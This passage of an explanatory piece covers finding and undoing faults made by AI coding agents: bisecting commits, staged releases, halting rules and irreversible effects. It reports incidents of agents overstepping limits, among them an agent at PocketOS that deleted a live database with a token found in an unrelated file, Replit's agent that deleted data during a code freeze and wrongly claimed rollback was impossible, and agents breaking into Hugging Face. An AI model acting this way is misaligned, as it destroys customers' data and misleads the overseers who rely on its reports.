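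Before anyone can reverse a bad commit, they have to find it. Suppose that the account software handled the photographer's account correctly a month ago and now deletes it, and that agents have made 1,000 commits in between. Nobody has to read them all. Git can check out the commit in the middle and run a test on it. If the test passes, the fault came later, and if it fails, the fault was already there. Either way, half of the commits are no longer suspects. If commit 618 introduced the fault, the search goes like this:

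```
Test   Commit   Result    Still suspected
 1      500     passes    501–1000
 2      750     fails     501–750
 3      625     fails     501–625
 4      562     passes    563–625
 5      593     passes    594–625
 6      609     passes    610–625
 7      617     passes    618–625
 8      621     fails     618–621
 9      619     fails     618–619
10      618     fails     618
```

Ten tests are enough for 1,000 commits because each test halves the number left to check (2^10 is 1,024). A million commits would take only 20 tests. Git's `bisect` command automates the search, so an agent can run it unattended if it has a test that detects the fault, but writing that test still requires somebody to know that the photographer's account should survive.

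The search can easily go wrong if the fault is intermittent. Suppose it shows up in only one run out of five. To reach commit 618, the search needs five faulty commits to fail their tests, and the chance of that is 0.2^5, or about 1 in 3,000. If commit 750 happens to pass, the search moves on to commits 751 to 1,000 and ends on a commit that didn't introduce the fault. Running each test 31 times fixes this, since a faulty commit would pass all 31 runs only about once in a thousand (0.8^31), but the search then takes up to 310 runs instead of ten.

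A commit that mixes changes is harder to diagnose and undo. If commit 618 changed 40 files to add a report, rename some functions and "simplify" the deletion rule, the search identifies the commit but not which of those changes caused the fault. Reverting the commit would also remove the report.

A bad commit is hardest to undo when later work depends on it. Suppose commit 618 added the function `is_inactive`, and the reminder emails, monthly report and storage cleanup all call it. Reverting the commit would remove the function and break all three features. Reverting those features as well would throw away a lot of good work. It is better to correct the function in a new commit and then check everything that calls it, because some callers may contain workarounds for the old mistake. Revert rates, including the flat one at the company that doubled its output, don't count repairs of this kind.

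### Releasing to a few customers first

In a staged release, a new version goes to a small share of customers, then to more if nothing goes wrong. An automatic rollback restores the old version if, say, the rate of error messages doubles. Many teams also put each new feature behind a feature flag, a switch that turns the feature off without a new release.

Suppose the company has 100,000 accounts and Program A would wrongly erase 3% of them. Releasing it to 1% of the accounts first would limit the loss to about 30 accounts instead of 3,000. But the automatic rollback probably wouldn't trigger, because Program A runs without an error message. The company would need a more relevant signal, such as the number of erased accounts that paid a bill this month. A small first stage can also miss rare faults. If a fault affects one account in 5,000, a stage of 1,000 accounts has only an 18% chance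 of including an affected account.

The release system can also fail. Microsoft normally sends changes through five groups of machines, the first of which holds no customer data. In an earlier outage, a bug in that system sent an update to all five groups at once, according to TechRadar's *Here's why your Microsoft Office stopped working this week*.

Even a release that goes to plan can leave a fault in place for months. In July 2026, Microsoft installed an update on the gateway servers that connect people to its email and many other services. The update passed its load tests and ran worldwide for more than three months (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*). But the tests had focused on weaker machines with fewer processor cores, and the defect was worse on newer machines with more cores. The simulated traffic was also unrealistic, according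 to Deccan Chronicle's *Bug Behind Microsoft Outage Lurked Undetected in Data Centres Since July* (2026).

According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), servers began to lock up on November 12 when three ordinary conditions coincided: maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the video-meeting service Teams had moved to the same gateways, and North American use was at its peak. The system automatically sent their traffic to healthy servers, which also locked up, and within two hours more than 80% of servers had stopped responding. Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) adds that barriers meant to keep a failure within one region didn't work.

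Microsoft's usual tools for undoing a change couldn't quickly undo this one because it was several months old. Engineers had to write a new update that restored the earlier behavior, then bring the servers back in batches so that waiting traffic didn't overwhelm them again. The outage lasted almost 24 hours. A staged release tests a change only under the conditions that occur during the stages, and this failure required a combination of conditions that didn't occur for three months.

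### When the loop should stop

A loop can also limit damage by stopping. The simplest limits cap attempts per task, turns per night and the amount of money the agents can spend. Attempt limits keep an agent from working all night on the wrong repair. Spending limits also keep the bill predictable. Digital IT News' *State of Code Abundance 2026 Released by CloudBees* (2026) reports that only 45% of leaders in a survey for CloudBees, which sells software-delivery tools, called their AI spending highly predictable from quarter to quarter.

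These limits don't respond to how the work is going, so a loop should also halt when failures rise. Suppose that about 10% of tasks normally fail the held-out tests, and that the loop halts whenever four or more tasks in a batch of ten fail:

| Share of tasks that fail | Chance of a halt after ten tasks | After twenty |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (normal) | 1% | 3% |
| 40% (something is wrong) | 62% | 85% |

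A healthy run of 100 tasks would then halt needlessly about 12% of the time, which seems acceptable given that the rule would stop most bad runs within 20 tasks. The rule should count failures in tests that the agent can't influence, because visible tests may keep passing while the program gets worse. It will still miss errors that the tests it counts don't cover. If none of them includes a backup program, the loop can spread a wrong definition of "inactive" all night without triggering the rule.

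A halt should revoke the agent's permission to act as well as alert a person. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects companies to let agents respond first when live systems fail, and expects this to work in many cases. But an agent may keep trying to repair a failure it can't handle. The people who step in then have to understand both the original fault and everything the agent did to it, perhaps while the agent is still making changes. This is a forecast, but agents repair the wrong problem often enough in experiments to make it plausible.

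### What a revert can't restore

None of these limits helps with an action that does all its damage at once. If Program A erases the photographer's account at 2 a.m. and somebody reverts the code at 9, the company has the correct program again and the pictures are still gone. Version control reverses changes to files in the repository, but a program's effects are mostly elsewhere:

| Effect | How to reverse it | What may stay lost |
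|---|---|---|
| Changed code | Revert the commit | Nothing, if no later work depends on it |
| Erased accounts | Restore last night's backup | Everything customers did since the backup |
| Wrong charges | Refund them | Bank fees and some goodwill |
| An email to 4,000 customers | Send a correction | The first email can't be unsent |
| A published password | Change it | Anything that someone copied in the meantime |

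Whether an action can be undone often depends on how a team designs the system around it. Program B's 30-day wait before erasing an account is one example. A company can also hold outgoing emails in a queue for an hour, or limit the database to erasing 50 accounts a night. But a delay helps only if somebody notices the mistake in time. The photographer hasn't logged in for 14 months and might not log in during the next 30 days, so the company should also send a warning.

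### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and customers. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's live database. The next day, founder Jer Crane published an account titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

The agent, Claude Opus 4.6 running in the coding tool Cursor, hit a credential mismatch during a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. Nobody had told it to delete anything, but it decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company.

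To delete the volume, the agent needed a token, a string of characters that authorizes commands. It searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, without knowing that it could also delete volumes. The agent sent a single deletion command, and Railway's system carried it out without requiring confirmation.

The volume held the live data. Railway kept the volume's backups in the same place, so those disappeared too. The deletion took nine seconds, and the most recent backup PocketOS could restore was three months old.

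On Saturday morning, customers arrived to pick up cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. Railway recovered the data after two days, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

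When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. A model's explanation after the fact is weak evidence of why it acted. The agent also quoted one of its safety rules, which banned destructive or irreversible "git commands" unless the user asked for them. Taken literally, that rule didn't cover deleting a storage volume. The rule itself apparently had a specification gap, although any sensible person would have understood its purpose.

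Railway's response, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms the main events and disputes some details. Crane had written that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but admitted that the website didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest path produced a token with too much access. Railway recovered the data from off-site copies it kept for disasters. The deletion had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable.

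Railway admitted that users who deleted a volume through its website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, while deletions through the API, the interface that programs use, took effect immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API.

Railway had reason to know about this danger. On April 13, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer reported deleting the wrong production volume with the same command. A Railway employee replied in the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the website. Nothing in the thread indicates that an agent was involved, so people can evidently make this mistake too.

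### Controls that would have stopped it

Any one of these controls would have prevented the deletion or made it much less harmful:

| Control | Likely result at PocketOS |
|---|---|
| A token that can only manage web domains | Railway refuses the command |
| No tokens for live systems where the agent can read them | The agent finds nothing to use |
| Approval on a device that the agent can't reach | A person has a chance to notice that the volume is live |
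| A 48-hour delay | The team cancels the deletion |
| Backups elsewhere, under a different token | The team restores recent data |

The narrow token is probably the best of these because it works even if nobody is paying attention. Crane asks for confirmations that an agent can't complete alone, which would help, but Anthropic's professional testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands when asked for permission. The request would at least have to include the name of the live database and a warning that the backups would be deleted too.

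A delay before permanent deletion also helps only if somebody notices the deletion in time. The support thread *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* says that when a customer deletes a volume, Railway freezes it and emails the administrators a link to restore it. A volume deleted on a Friday afternoon would be gone by Sunday afternoon unless an administrator read the email and restored the volume over the weekend.

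The delay doesn't cover every way to lose data, either. In a later thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, the customer docrocket-mad had emptied a database by running a command inside it, which left the volume in place. According to a reply, Railway could do nothing unless the customer had made or enabled backups. The customer pointed to the off-site copies that had saved PocketOS. A company is therefore safer with its own backups, and it should practice restoring them before it needs to.

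Computing reports that many people on X blamed Crane for letting an agent work so close to live data. The criticism is partly fair, since PocketOS stored the token where the agent could find it. But the same setup is probably common, and Crane is right that a written rule can't be the only protection, because it can only influence what an agent tries to do. Withholding permissions limits what the agent can do even if it ignores the rule.

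Even permissions only work if the agent can't get around them. Hochstein notes that OpenAI agents used previously unknown security flaws to break into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. That is far from ordinary coding work, but it is a good reason to keep the backups where even an agent with stolen credentials can't reach them.

### Replit and Kiro

The most famous earlier case happened in July 2025. *When AI Code Hits Production* reports that Replit's coding agent deleted a production database on day nine of a 12-day experiment by Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr. Woodruff (2026), in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, adds that this happened during an explicit code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. As at PocketOS, the agent had been given an instruction in words, but its permissions still allowed the deletion. Lemkin also reported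 that the agent claimed a rollback was impossible, but the rollback worked. People who have just lost data should check for themselves what they can recover.

The facts of the third case are disputed. In *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’*, the Financial Times reported that a system at AWS was down for 13 hours in December 2025 after engineers let Amazon's Kiro tool make changes. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* reports that Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes, but that it had its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected.

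Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", a misconfigured role, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. The disruption affected one service, which customers use to track their costs, in one of 39 regions, and no customer had asked about it. Amazon said the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS was entirely false. It also began requiring peer review for access to live systems.

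Amazon's reply doesn't address whether Kiro chose to delete the environment. It's quite possible that both accounts of the December event are right, since either a narrower role or a gentler repair would have prevented the damage. Gizmodo fairly responds to Amazon that a person could have made the same error, but in this case an agent did. AWS never published its internal report, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, so outsiders can't settle the matter. For other teams, Amazon's explanation and PocketOS's experience lead to the same remedy, which is to give an agent its own narrow permissions instead of its operator's.

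### How often generated errors reach production

Three incidents can't show how common such failures are. Surveys give alarming figures, but the companies behind them sell remedies. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports a survey for Undo from July and August 2026. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) identifies Undo as the survey's sponsor and a seller of bug-diagnosis tools. Other surveys come from Qodo (*89% of Enterprise Engineering Teams Have Experienced an AI-Generated Code Incident*), Aikido (*State of AI, Developers, & Security*) and New Relic (covered by IT Brief UK).

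| Sponsor | What it sells | Question | Share answering yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo | Tools for diagnosing bugs | Incident or outage linked to AI coding tools, past six months | 81% of 300 leaders |
| New Relic | Monitoring | Production failure linked to AI-generated code, past six months | 82% |
| Qodo | Code review | Any AI-related production incident | 89% of 500 engineers and leaders |
| Aikido | Security software | "Serious incident" linked to AI code | 20% of 450 people |

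The range from 20% to 89% probably reflects how the questions were worded and who was asked more than any real difference. A sponsor's interest may well influence which questions it asks and which answers it puts in the headline, though it doesn't make the figures false.

Even an accurate "at least one" figure doesn't give an error rate, because it depends on how many changes a company makes. If every company shipped 60 AI-assisted changes in six months, a failure rate of about 1 in 37 would give 81% of them at least one incident. With 6,000 changes each, a rate of 1 in 3,600 would be enough:

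```
1 − (1 − 1/37)^60        ≈ 0.81
1 − (1 − 1/3,600)^6,000  ≈ 0.81
```

Undo surveyed large companies with complex software, so the second case may be closer to the truth. The surveys also need a comparison with human-written code, since most large companies would presumably report at least one incident linked to it over the same six months.

Measurements per change are more informative. Woodruff cites a Faros AI analysis of about 22,000 developers, in which production incidents per pull request rose by 242.7% on teams that used AI heavily. If that is right, each change became more than three times as likely to cause an incident, and the teams also made more changes. But other things about these teams may have changed too, and pull requests written with AI are often larger than those written by a person. A fairer comparison would count incidents per line or per feature.

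### Who or what caused an outage

All these figures depend on someone being able to tell which incidents AI caused, and the surveys give reason to doubt that. In Undo's survey, 93% of the leaders said that an AI hallucination had led to a wrong diagnosis of an issue's root cause, and 35% of AI-generated code reached production before the engineers fully understood it. Some teams in the JetBrains survey couldn't easily track which changes AI made, which makes it hard to tell whether AI caused a particular failure.

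In November 2026, seven organizations had major outages within five days, by Woodruff's count, including Microsoft, the bank Chase and the Federal Aviation Administration, which grounded flights across the United States. Many people quickly suspected AI, but Microsoft said its outage was "not related to cyber or AI / agents", according to Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365*.

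Microsoft sells AI tools, so it has an interest in that answer, and its early explanations changed. *Microsoft Outage* (Tsai, 2026) lists them in order, from failed health checks to a problem with a network upgrade to the software defect from July. Still, the final explanation is specific and accounts for how the failure spread, and there is no good evidence against Microsoft's denial.

Woodruff, who warns that companies are shipping more AI-written code than they can review, accepts the denial and concedes that nobody can point to a November outage caused by AI-written code. Woodruff treats the outages as a baseline, since people following an established process also let a serious defect run for months. That seems right, because the outages are evidence that old faults are hard to undo, whoever wrote them, but not of how often agents produce such faults.

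Amazon linked incidents to AI-assisted changes in an internal briefing in March, but according to Woodruff, it denied in a public correction that AI-written code had caused any of the outages. Both statements could be true, because an "AI-assisted" change could include, for example, faulty code that an engineer wrote after following bad advice from a model.

A company could get a better figure from its own history. If agents commit under their own accounts, engineers can trace each incident to a commit and compare the rates for agents and people. The comparison would need many incidents, since 8 from 2,000 agent commits and 3 from 1,000 human commits are too few to tell the rates apart. Even with perfect records, responsibility for some incidents would be arguable. If engineers trace an incident to Program A, the agent made the commit, but a person wrote the instruction that never defined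 "inactive".
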